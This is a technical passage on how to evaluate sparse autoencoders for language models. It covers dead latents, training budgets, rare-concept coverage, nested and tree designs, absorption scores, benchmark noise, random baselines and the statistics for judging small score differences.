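The first step removed only about 7% and 9% of the latents, those with too few examples. Most of the excluded latents were common enough to test but did not fire reliably on passages cut to about 20 tokens.

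These exclusions can hide differences between widths. For the *SAEBench* SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, average sensitivity before the shortened-passage test was 0.92 with about 4,000 latents, 0.88 with 16,000 and 0.83 with 65,000. After the test it was 0.98 at all three widths. Some of the original difference may have come from latents that work well but need a long context, but the test also removed more latents from the wider dictionaries. The decline Tian and colleagues found between 65,000 and 1 million latents may therefore understate the real one, since it compares about half of one dictionary with a fifth of the other.

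The team saw the same decline with other cut-offs for the shortened-passage test. The team's adjustment for firing rates cannot bring back latents that the test excluded. A fairer way to compare would be to choose a range of firing rates in advance, keep reading text until each sampled latent in that range had 15 examples, use longer passages, and report the share of latents excluded alongside the average.

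### When a silent latent counts as dead

Studies use different windows to decide whether a latent is dead. Templeton and colleagues use 10 million tokens, as does *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Minegishi and colleagues count a latent as dead if it does not fire during 1,000 training steps. O'Neill and colleagues, whose SAEs are for scientific abstracts, use the last full pass through the training data. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, uses the whole training collection and its training queries. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with artificial features, uses the evaluation set.

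When a window is measured in steps, its length in tokens depends on the batch size. *SAEBench* trains on batches of 2,048 tokens and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* mostly on batches of 131,072, so 1,000 steps could mean 2 million tokens or 131 million. A latent that fires once per 10 million tokens has an 81% chance of looking dead in the shorter window and almost no chance in the longer one. Any count of dead latents should therefore be reported with the window's length in tokens.

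The window can also affect which latents the SAE learns. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* uses an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the rest of the SAE missed. A latent for a very rare concept can count as dead because the concept has not appeared for 10 million tokens, and this training may change what the latent detects. The paper therefore describes one firing per 10 million tokens as "in some sense the minimum density", although the auxiliary loss has a small weight and may leave some rarer latents unchanged.

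Other latents really are dead. If a latent's value before ReLU is negative on every input, its output is always zero and ordinary training gives it no signal to change. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Chaudhry, Yano and Monod argue that this comes from a fault in the optimization, not just from unvaried data. In one of their artificial tests, where the true directions overlapped heavily, over 95% of latents died in a TopK SAE without an auxiliary loss, compared with about 41% in their own design. More training text alone would probably not revive such latents.

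Changing the loss can work much better. *Explanations that Transfer* reports that, for an SAE with 9,216 latents on Google's Gemini embeddings, adding an auxiliary loss cut the number of dead latents from about 2,713 to 38 with the same training text.

An evaluator can distinguish rarely active latents from dead ones by running the SAE on more text. Suppose 30% of latents are silent over 10 million tokens. If 29% are still silent over 100 million, nearly all of those are probably dead. If only 10% are still silent, most of the original 30% were just rarely active.

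### How many tokens to train on

*SAEBench* tested TopK and ReLU SAEs with about 16,000 latents after 0, 5, 15, 50, 150 and 500 million training tokens. Many scores made most of their gains by 50 million tokens and improved slowly after that. *SAEBench* warns that a small rise in a score may still reflect an important change in quality, and that longer training may be worthwhile, especially for larger dictionaries.

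The early plateau is also weak evidence about rare concepts, because the benchmark's labelled tasks use common properties such as sentiment, language and first letters. A concept that appears once per 10 million tokens would appear about 5 times in the first 50 million training tokens and 50 times in the full 500 million, so its latent could still be forming long after the average scores had levelled off.

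Reconstruction can take far longer to settle. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that the tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as

$$N_{\text{train}} \propto L^{0.6}$$

for GPT-2 small, where $L$ is the width, and as $L^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. Going from 16,000 to 1 million latents would then take 12 to 15 times as many tokens. In one set of runs with 65,536 latents, convergence took about 2 to 8 billion tokens, depending on the learning rate. The team trained its 16-million-latent SAE on 40 billion tokens but did not have enough computing power to reach convergence. About 7% of its latents were dead.

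The exponent is below 1, so the number of training tokens per latent falls as the dictionary grows. The paper notes that this trend must eventually fail, because each latent would otherwise receive almost no training signal. *SAEBench* trains every width on the same 500 million tokens, so its widest SAEs may be the furthest from convergence. Some apparent effects of width could therefore come from too little training.

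### Finding more cases without reading more text

When a concept is very rare, searching for text that contains it takes much less work than reading billions of random tokens. *SAEBench* uses examples collected this way in its sparse-probing tasks. At least 20% of the examples in each task are positive, so a test set of 1,000 has about 200 or more positives. That is enough to measure a recall of 0.8 with a standard error of at most 0.03, however rare the concept is in ordinary text.

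However, text collected this way makes precision look too high. Suppose a concept occurs once per million tokens, and its latent has a recall of 0.8 but fires wrongly on one other token per million. In ordinary text, its precision is $0.8/(0.8+1)$, or 0.44. In a collection where the concept makes up 1% of tokens, its precision is above 0.999.

To measure precision on ordinary text, a person or language model needs to check only the tokens where this latent fires. It would fire about 180 times in 100 million tokens. These checks cannot measure recall, because they leave out the tokens where the latent did not fire.

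Searching can also bias recall, because a keyword search finds the most obvious cases. Reweighting corrects this if the evaluator knows how likely each document was to enter the sample. Suppose the evaluator keeps every document containing a keyword and a random 1% of the others. The latent fires on 90 of 100 cases in the first group and 2 of 5 in the second. The simple recall is 92 out of 105, or 0.88. But each case in the second group stands for 100, so the corrected estimate is

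$$\frac{90 + 2 \times 100}{100 + 5 \times 100} = 0.48.$$

The correction is very uncertain with only five cases in the second group, but it shows how much the keyword search could be hiding.

### Training on specialised text

The same approach can help an SAE learn rare concepts. In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), Muhamed, Diab and Smith started with an existing SAE of 16,384 latents for Gemma-2b. They used 9,200 tokens of physics text to search a web corpus for similar passages, then trained the SAE further on the 13.9 million tokens they found. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keywords, especially on a different kind of physics text. Training repeatedly on the original 9,200 tokens improved results on similar text but worsened them on the different kind, probably because the SAE had learned the format of the examples.

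To test coverage, Muhamed and colleagues counted the words that were among the top ten next tokens promoted by at least one latent's decoder direction. The specialised SAE covered more of the rare physics words than an SAE trained further on general web text. This is useful evidence about which words latents promote, but a latent that promotes "boson" may not fire on every mention of bosons.

They also tried giving more weight to the examples that the SAE reconstructs worst. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ in a batch of $B$, this tilted loss is

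$$\mathcal{L}_t = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} e^{t\ell_i}\right).$$

When $t$ is close to zero, this is the ordinary average, and when $t$ is very large, it is close to the worst loss in the batch. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the result is about 2 for $t$ close to zero, 2.43 for $t=1$ and 2.93 for $t=10$. The specialised SAEs trained with a large $t$ covered even more of the rare words, and their latents fired more broadly. Muhamed and colleagues describe this as higher recall in exchange for less precise control. The method can also be slow or numerically unstable, and it may favour examples that are merely noisy, because a high loss doesn't prove that an example contains a rare concept.

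In a practical test, they used latents to remove gender information from a classifier that had to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. Accuracy on the worst-performing group was 76.0% with general SAEs and 88.5% with specialised ones. Retraining the classifier after removing the latents almost eliminated this difference, with accuracy reaching 89.0% for general SAEs and 89.5% for specialised ones.

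Other studies train on larger specialised collections. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) trained SAEs for two Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained roughly 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of the same width. This suggests that they captured more of the medical content, but it does not show how many medical concepts gained a latent.

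Training an SAE on specialised text can also make it worse on general text. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, compared several ways to adapt an SAE to United Nations debates, using 1 billion tokens of training text. Training the whole SAE further raised the variance it explained on the debates from about 0.69 to 0.85, but lowered it on general text from 0.72 to 0.52. When they instead kept the original SAE fixed and trained 1,024 extra latents on its reconstruction errors, explained variance rose to 0.77 on the debates and stayed at 0.72 on general text. L0 on general text barely changed, so the new latents seem to have been mostly inactive there.

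Before starting such training, an evaluator should check that a lack of text is the problem. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend testing the training data, the training objective and the encoder's accuracy separately. An encoder that processes each input in one step can miss a concept even when the decoder has a suitable direction for it, and more text about the concept may not fix that.

### A budget for 200 concepts

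Suppose an evaluator has 200 concepts, and word lists supply the labels at no cost. The evaluator wants the equivalent of 100 independent cases for choosing each concept's latent and another 100 for testing it. Assuming that clustering halves the effective number of cases, the evaluator collects 30 million tokens of ordinary text for the selection set and another 30 million for the test set.

| Concepts | Mentions per million tokens | Cases expected in 30 million tokens | Equivalent independent cases | Source of cases |
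|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 | Ordinary text |
| 60 | 100 | 3,000 | 1,500 | Ordinary text |
| 50 | 10 | 300 | 150 | Ordinary text |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 15 | Targeted search |
| 20 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.5 | Targeted search |

Ordinary text is enough for the first 150 concepts. For the other 50, the evaluator searches for 200 passages per concept, each from a different document, and divides them between the two sets. At 128 tokens per passage, this adds only 1.28 million tokens, for a total of about 61 million. Covering the rarest group with ordinary text alone would take about 2.3 billion tokens for each set.

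The evaluator can save some of this work by first collecting only ten passages for each rare concept. By the frequency rule for Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary with 65,000 alive latents would probably have no latent for most concepts mentioned fewer than about 15 times per million tokens. A latent with a recall of 0.8 would almost certainly fire on at least three of the ten passages. If every latent that does so also fires often on unrelated text, the concept probably has no good latent, and the evaluator has little reason to collect the other 190 passages.

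Estimating precision for the rarest group requires more ordinary text. If a latent never fires wrongly in 30 million tokens, its rate of false firings could still be as high as 0.1 per million, the same as the concept's own frequency. With a recall of 0.8, its precision could be as low as 0.44. Running the 20 chosen latents over 1 billion unlabelled tokens would give a much better estimate. Even at that rate of false firings, each latent would fire only about 180 times, for a total of about 3,600 firings to check.

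More tokens do not remove the uncertainty that comes from the number of concepts. If the 200 concepts are a random sample from a longer list and 60% of them have a suitable latent, the standard error of that coverage figure is about 3.5 percentage points. For a group of 20 concepts, it is about 11 points. Reducing this error requires testing more concepts.

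## Comparing dictionaries and deciding whether a difference is real

Evaluators often use these scores to choose a dictionary or to argue that one SAE training method is better than another. *SAEBench* compared more than 200 SAEs, with widths from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and no width or design scored best on every metric.

Wider dictionaries generally had better reconstruction and automated description scores, whatever the design. But they also had more absorption, though only slightly more in Matryoshka SAEs, so someone who picked a dictionary by its reconstruction score would tend to get one with a lot of absorption. Most designs also got worse at spurious correlation removal (SCR) as they got wider. This test starts with a classifier that has learned to use people's gender to predict their profession. The evaluator sets a fixed number of latents to zero and measures how much of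 the bias disappears. That number is a smaller share of a wider dictionary, but scores still declined with width when the evaluator zeroed more latents.

Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but they had the best scores on five of the eight metrics when L0 was between 40 and 200. The five were absorption, probing with a single latent, spurious correlation removal (SCR), targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and RAVEL. TPP and RAVEL both test how well latents separate concepts. TPP checks whether zeroing the latents for one profession harms only the classifier for that profession. RAVEL checks whether editing latents can change the country a model gives for Paris without changing the language.

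These results come mainly from Gemma-2-2B. On Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage on SCR. *SAEBench* suggests that small models may represent concepts such as professions too weakly for tests like this to work.

### Nested dictionaries

In a Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, the latents have a fixed order, and the first few thousand must reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. Bussmann and colleagues trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents with smaller dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents nested inside it. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes, the loss is

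$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

There is no sparsity penalty because BatchTopK already limits how many latents fire.

Suppose a punctuation latent is in the smallest dictionary and a question-mark latent is in a larger one. On a question mark, the model's activation is $p + q$, where $p$ and $q$ are perpendicular and have length 1. If both latents fire, the smallest dictionary reconstructs $p$, with a squared error of 1, and the full dictionary reconstructs $p + q$ exactly. If the question-mark latent absorbs $p$, the full reconstruction is still perfect and one fewer latent fires, but the smallest dictionary now reconstructs nothing and its error rises to 2. In an ordinary SAE, only the full reconstruction's error counts, so absorption reduces the number of latents that fire without increasing that error.

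On Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for a Matryoshka SAE, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE used one latent per first letter on average, instead of three. But it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

The effect also appeared in a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, a latent for female words such as "she" and "girl" did not fire on "Lily" because another latent responded to that name. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a latent for "Lily", but its general latent for female words still fired on the name.

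The nested loss does not protect against absorption when the general and specific latents enter at the same level. In the Gemma dictionary, 34,816 latents, more than half the total, were outside all four smaller dictionaries, and absorption could occur between any two of them as it does in an ordinary SAE. Drawing new sizes at random for each batch would separate such pairs some of the time, but Bussmann and colleagues found that fixed sizes scored slightly better. The small inner dictionaries also have to reconstruct far more features than they have latents for, which encourages hedging.

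### Two proposals from 2026

Jin and colleagues try to reduce splitting and absorption without nested dictionaries. Their method, C²R, adds a penalty on pairs of latents with similar decoder directions. Let $Z_i$ be the list of latent $i$'s activations on every token in a training batch, $n(i)$ the latent whose decoder direction is closest to that of latent $i$, and $\rho_i$ the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if it is negative. The penalty is

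$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C²R}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \rho_i^2\,\big(\lVert Z_i\rVert_2 + \lVert Z_{n(i)}\rVert_2\big).$$

Suppose a concept appears on 100 tokens at strength 1. If a single latent fires on all of them, its norm is $\sqrt{100}$, or 10. If two latents fire on 50 tokens each, their norms add up to $2\sqrt{50}$, about 14.1. An L1 penalty would be 100 in both cases, so only the new penalty is lower with a single latent. But the weight $\rho_i^2$ is small when the split latents point in fairly different directions. It is 0.25 for the comma and full-stop latents from earlier, which have a similarity of 0.5.

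Jin and colleagues trained each design five times on Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. The table gives averages with 95% intervals. OrtSAE is another design that penalises similar decoder directions. The prediction score measures how well the model keeps its original predictions when it runs on the reconstruction, and a perfect score is 1.

| Design | Absorption | Latents per first letter | Prediction score |
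|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.10 ± 0.07 | 0.9621 ± 0.0006 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.07 ± 0.04 | 0.9597 ± 0.0008 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.06 ± 0.02 | 0.9615 ± 0.0006 |
| C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.04 ± 0.02 | 0.9628 ± 0.0004 |

C²R clearly reduced absorption compared with BatchTopK and preserved the model's predictions. The Matryoshka SAEs had lower absorption than C²R in this test, and the two intervals don't overlap, although the paper says that C²R had the best absorption.

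The splitting results are much weaker. With 26 letters, an average of 1.04 means one extra latent in the whole alphabet, and 1.10 means two or three. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, even with five runs of each design.

C²R's drawbacks appear to be modest. Doubling the penalty made reconstruction worse, which limits how far it can reduce absorption. About 0.9% of latents were dead, compared with 0.06% for BatchTopK. Jin and colleagues also warn that the penalty may suppress latents for distinct features that have similar directions.

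*Tree SAE* builds a hierarchy into the dictionary by giving many latents a parent. A latent with a parent can fire only when its parent does:

$$z_i^{*} = z_i\,\mathbf{1}\big[z^{*}_{\text{parent}(i)} > 0\big].$$

Training uses a nested loss like that of a Matryoshka SAE and periodically moves dead latents to parents with a high reconstruction loss. If a question-mark latent has the punctuation latent as its parent, it can fire only when the punctuation latent does, which rules out complete absorption between the two. But if the punctuation latent fails to fire on a question mark for some other reason, the question-mark latent can't fire either.

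On GPT-2 small, with about 24,600 latents and an L0 of 32 to 80, Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and both did better than TopK SAEs. Tree SAEs also reconstructed activations better than the other two. At about 6,000 latents, Tree SAEs did better than Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, but this advantage disappeared in larger dictionaries.

The main drawback is more dead latents, since a latent gets little training if its parent rarely fires. An auxiliary loss on every layer of the tree can revive some of them, but *Tree SAE* applied it only to the top layer in the main experiments because that gave better reconstruction.

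*Tree SAE* also shows that firing together is not enough to identify one latent as another's parent. One latent for time words such as "morning" and "weekdays" fired weakly whenever a latent for political words such as "Republican" did. A test based only on firing together would count the political latent as a child of the time latent. The paper therefore also trains a linear probe to detect the child's firings and requires both latents' decoder directions to be close to the probe's direction.

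### Comparing at the same L0

Absorption, splitting, reconstruction and probe scores all change with L0, so a difference in L0 can look like a difference in quality. For BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues measured absorption of 0.49 at an L0 of 40, and Jin and colleagues measured 0.19 at an L0 of 100. The two studies used different training text, but much of the gap probably comes from the difference in L0.

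Matching L0 exactly can be difficult with a sparsity penalty, which only comes close to the target. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs let the designer set L0 directly. Suppose an old design has an absorption rate of 0.30 at an L0 of 40 and 0.20 at 80, and a new design aimed at 40 ends up at 64 with a rate of 0.24. If the old design's rate falls linearly with log L0, it would be about 0.23 at 64, so the new design is no improvement, even though its rate is lower than the old design's at 40.

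Dictionaries should be compared at several matched L0 values, because their ranking can change with L0. In *SAEBench*, BatchTopK SAEs had the best reconstruction when L0 was below 100, but most designs were about equal between 100 and 500. Matryoshka SAEs often lost their advantage above 200. *SAEBench* recommends that researchers proposing a new design train several SAEs with an L0 between 20 and 200, alongside directly comparable baselines. Each point on the resulting curve is a separate training run, so one lucky run is also easier to spot.

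### How much a score varies when the SAE stays the same

Even at the same L0, two scores can differ because of randomness in the evaluation. Chanin measured this in a May 2026 audit of six *SAEBench* metrics. He ran each evaluation five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, changing only the evaluation's random seed, so any variation in the scores was noise.

If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, single scores for two SAEs must differ by more than

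$$t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

for 95% confidence that the SAEs really differ. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy. The value of $t$ is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise.

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
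| Probing with five latents, 5 datasets | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Probing with five latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated description | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, zeroing 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, zeroing 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The 113 datasets come from Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison of SAE probes with ordinary probes. Averaging over them reduces noise. This version also tunes the probe's penalty by cross-validation, which makes the score less sensitive to how the evaluator trains the probe. At the other extreme, a TPP score would have to nearly double before a single comparison gave good evidence of a real difference.

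These thresholds vary between SAEs. For a Llama-3.1-8B dictionary, the standard deviation with one latent was 0.003 on both sets of datasets, which gives a threshold of about 0.012 for each. The larger set was much less noisy on the first SAE but not on this one. Chanin recommends remeasuring the noise for the SAE being evaluated when the result matters.

### A test with known features

A metric with little noise can still be consistently misleading. To check for this, Chanin used *SynthSAEBench*, which generates artificial activations from known features. The version he used has 16,384 features with random directions. Of these, 10,880 form 128 trees in which a feature can occur only when its parent does, and never with its siblings. The other 5,504 are independent. As in natural language, a few features are common and most are rare.

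He trained 35 SAEs on these activations, using five designs at seven L0 values from 15 to 45. Each had 4,096 latents, so he assumed they would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. Better SAEs should score higher on probing tasks for those features. Tasks on the other 12,288 features served as negative controls, since a better SAE should have little advantage on features that none had learned.

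Chanin measured true quality in two ways. The direction score pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarity between the directions in each pair. The firing score is how well each latent detects the feature it correlates with most, measured by F1. The next table shows how closely the ranking by probe accuracy agreed with the ranking by true quality, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

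| Latents in the probe | Learned features, direction score | Learned features, firing score | Negative controls, direction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 | 0.19 |

Probe accuracy was a reasonable guide to whether the latents had the right directions, but a much poorer guide to whether they fired at the right times, because a probe's cut-off can be high enough to exclude weak false firings.

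With 16 latents, the probing task was also too easy to show which dictionaries were better. On single learned features, almost every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, even though the direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The negative controls worked less well on two other versions of the artificial data, one in which features occurred 1.5 times as often and one in which their strength varied more. On unlearned features, the agreement between probe accuracy and the direction score rose to 0.73 and 0.67 respectively, though each test used only nine SAEs. Chanin attributes this to a probe's ability to detect an unlearned feature through latents for features that tend to occur with it. A better dictionary can therefore score higher on a concept for which it has no latent.

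SCR and TPP did much worse. Chanin built a perfect SAE directly from the true features, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than it on SCR. With 500 latents zeroed, better SAEs tended to have lower SCR scores. At TPP's usual setting, its scores were almost unrelated to the direction score. Chanin advises against using either metric.

This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, because SCR and TPP are two of the five metrics on which those SAEs did best in *SAEBench*. The other three are absorption, probing and RAVEL. Jin and colleagues also rely on SCR and TPP to argue that C²R helps with practical tasks.

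### Telling similar SAEs apart

Chanin also scored SAEs repeatedly while they trained on Gemma-2-2B, to test whether the metrics could distinguish them. The first group contained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, each with an L0 of 50 or 100. For each metric, he divided the spread between the SAEs by the random variation between checkpoints of the same SAE. The ratio was about 14 for reconstruction error, 5 to 7 for probing on 113 datasets, 4 for one-latent probing on five datasets and 1.8 for description scores. Most of the metrics could therefore distinguish very different SAEs. But when the tests zeroed 500 latents, SCR and TPP scores fell during training, as if training made the SAEs worse.

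The second group was closer to what researchers usually compare. It contained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in the number of nested sizes sampled at each training step. Chanin trained each variant three times with different random seeds and split the variation in each score into three parts.

| Metric | Due to the variant | Due to the training seed | Due to changes between checkpoints |
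|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| Automated description | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 5% | 71% | 24% |

In simulations with no real differences, the variant's share exceeded 20% less than once in 1,000 trials. Only seven of the 34 scores exceeded 20%, and four of those were basic measures such as reconstruction error. The other three were RAVEL's main score and the two scores for probing on 113 datasets, one using one latent and the other using five.

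A low share doesn't prove that a metric is faulty, because the four variants may represent concepts about equally well. But a researcher who trained each variant once and probed it on five datasets would still have found a winner, determined mostly by the training seed. Checking a second metric might not have helped. Rankings from different metrics were broadly similar for the first group of SAEs (average correlation 0.44), but not for the four variants (0.08). Even one-latent and ten-latent probing on the same five datasets tended to rank the variants in opposite orders.

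### What the audit means for absorption scores

The audit left out the absorption score, so there is no similar estimate of its noise and no comparison with known features. This gap is serious because the case for Matryoshka SAEs, C²R and Tree SAEs depends heavily on that score.

The repeated runs by Jin and colleagues give a rough estimate of the noise. If their intervals use the $t$ distribution, the standard deviation between training runs was about 0.019 for BatchTopK and 0.015 for C²R. By the rule above, two single runs would need to differ by about 0.06 to 0.08. The gap of 0.44 that Bussmann and colleagues reported between BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs is far larger. Even with five runs of each method, the difference would need to be about 0.023, so the gap of 0.016 between OrtSAE and C²R is not established.

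Small gaps can also reverse from one model to another. In single runs, C²R had less absorption than a Matryoshka SAE on Qwen3-8B (0.002 versus 0.003) but more on Llama-3-8B (0.041 versus 0.035). Neither result is a good reason to prefer one design over the other.

Repeating the test can't show whether the score measures absorption, but *SynthSAEBench* could help because its trees record which features always occur with a more general one. An evaluator could count how often a general latent is inactive when its feature is present, then check whether the absorption score ranks SAEs in the same order. For now, a large drop in the score is good evidence that the latents for first letters have fewer gaps, but weaker evidence about other concepts, since nearly all the published scores come from spelling.

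### Random baselines

A score also needs to be well above what a random dictionary would get. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), by Korznikov and colleagues, reports that baselines with random features matched trained SAEs on description scores, sparse probing and editing the model's behaviour. If that is right, good scores on those tests do not show that training found meaningful features.

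Chanin got a different result with his own two controls, both based on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents. One had random weights, with thresholds set to give the same L0 as the original. The other kept the trained encoder but shuffled the decoder directions, so each latent fired as before but had the wrong direction. To save computing time, he used fewer datasets and latents than usual for some of the tests.

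| Test | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated description | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, zeroing 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

Chanin's SAE with random weights did clearly worse than the trained one on every test. Benson and colleagues may have reached a different result because they used a different baseline. They trained the encoder around random decoder directions, and a baseline like that could do much better than Chanin's completely untrained SAE.

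Even so, the random SAE's probing score of 0.744 would look respectable on its own. The trained SAE scored only 0.114 higher on this test, so an improvement of 0.02 would be about a sixth of the gain from training.

Shuffling the decoder had almost no effect on probing and description scores because both depend only on when latents fire. A dictionary can therefore do well on these tests even if its decoder directions are useless. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to detect concepts, but anyone who plans to edit the model with the latents also needs a test that uses the decoder, such as RAVEL.

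### Whether latents recur when training is repeated

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* found that only about 30% of latents recurred between training runs with different random starting weights. Many latents may therefore be accidents of one run rather than features of the model.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that suitable training can make dictionaries much more consistent. Their measure is the average similarity under the best one-to-one pairing of two dictionaries:

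$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{L}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big|\cos(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)})\big|.$$

Here $d_i$ and $d'_j$ are decoder directions from the two runs, and $\pi$ is the pairing. TopK SAEs trained on language-model activations reached about 0.80. Song and colleagues attribute the 30% figure to the standard design.

The two numbers measure different things, one the average similarity between matched latents and the other the share of latents that recur. If 60% of latents had a perfect match and the other 40% had a similarity of 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but only 60% would recur by a strict standard. If only 30% had a perfect match and the rest stayed at 0.5, the average would still be 0.65. The reply therefore shows that consistency can be fairly high, but not that 80% of latents recur.

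Song and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect consistency from TopK SAEs. Suppose no two different codes with at most $k$ active latents produce the same vector, and the SAE reconstructs a sufficiently varied set of data perfectly. Then any two such SAEs must have the same latents, apart from their order and scale. In a small artificial test with 16 features in eight dimensions, TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. But that test used the correct width and $k$, which nobody knows for a real language model, and real SAEs don't reconstruct activations perfectly.

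Consistency doesn't guarantee good latents, either. The training loss rewards absorption, so two runs may well develop the same gaps. Two runs can also have the same coverage without covering the same concepts. For example, each might have latents for 120 of 200 concepts, with only 100 covered in both. Coverage would be 60% each time, but 40 concepts would have a latent in only one dictionary. If a dictionary lacks a latent for one of those concepts, training again could produce it. Anyone comparing two designs should also expect some concepts to gain or lose a latent by chance.

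### Judging a difference of 0.02

Suppose SAE A scores 0.74 on one-latent probing and SAE B scores 0.72, at the same width and L0. Whether this difference is real depends on which datasets the evaluator used, how many times they ran the test, and whether the claim is about these two dictionaries or about the methods that produced them.

For a claim about the two dictionaries, the evaluator can repeat the test with different evaluation seeds. If each SAE has $S$ scores, the averages must differ by more than

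$$t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S}.$$

This comes to $2.27s$ for three seeds and $1.46s$ for five. Chanin gives the same formula but reports roughly $1.6s$ and $1.0s$, which are too lenient. With $s = 0.009$ and three seeds, Chanin's threshold would be about 0.014, and an evaluator using it would wrongly treat a difference of 0.02 as clearly established.

To compare two training methods, the evaluator has to train several SAEs with each one. Suppose three training runs of method A score 0.742, 0.725 and 0.751, and three of method B score 0.722, 0.731 and 0.705. The averages differ by 0.02, but the standard deviation within each method is about 0.013. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.01 to 0.05, so method B could be slightly better.

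| Claim | Evidence | Difference needed | Is 0.02 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary A beats dictionary B | 5 datasets, one evaluation each | 0.035 | No |
| Dictionary A beats dictionary B | 5 datasets, three evaluations each | 0.020 | Borderline |
| Dictionary A beats dictionary B | 5 datasets, five evaluations each | 0.013 | Yes |
| Dictionary A beats dictionary B | 113 datasets, one evaluation each | 0.004 | Yes |
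| Method A beats method B | Three training runs each | 0.030 | No |
| Method A beats method B | Five training runs each | 0.019 | Barely |

The last row assumes that the difference and the variation stay the same as the evaluator adds runs. In practice, both will change. The evaluator would need about eight runs of each method for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.02. Adding evaluation seeds can't replace these runs, because it only measures the same dictionaries again.

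The result may also depend on the choice of tasks. Suppose A's advantage has a standard deviation of 0.08 across tasks. With 113 independent tasks, the 95% interval for its average advantage on similar tasks is about 0.005 to 0.035. With 35 tasks, it is about −0.007 to 0.047, and it would be wider if many of the tasks came from the same few datasets.

Testing more metrics makes a chance difference more likely to look real. If two SAEs are equally good and an evaluator compares them on eight independent metrics, there is about a 34% chance that at least one metric will show a difference at the 95% level. The evaluator should therefore choose the main metric before seeing the results and confirm any unexpected difference on new training runs.
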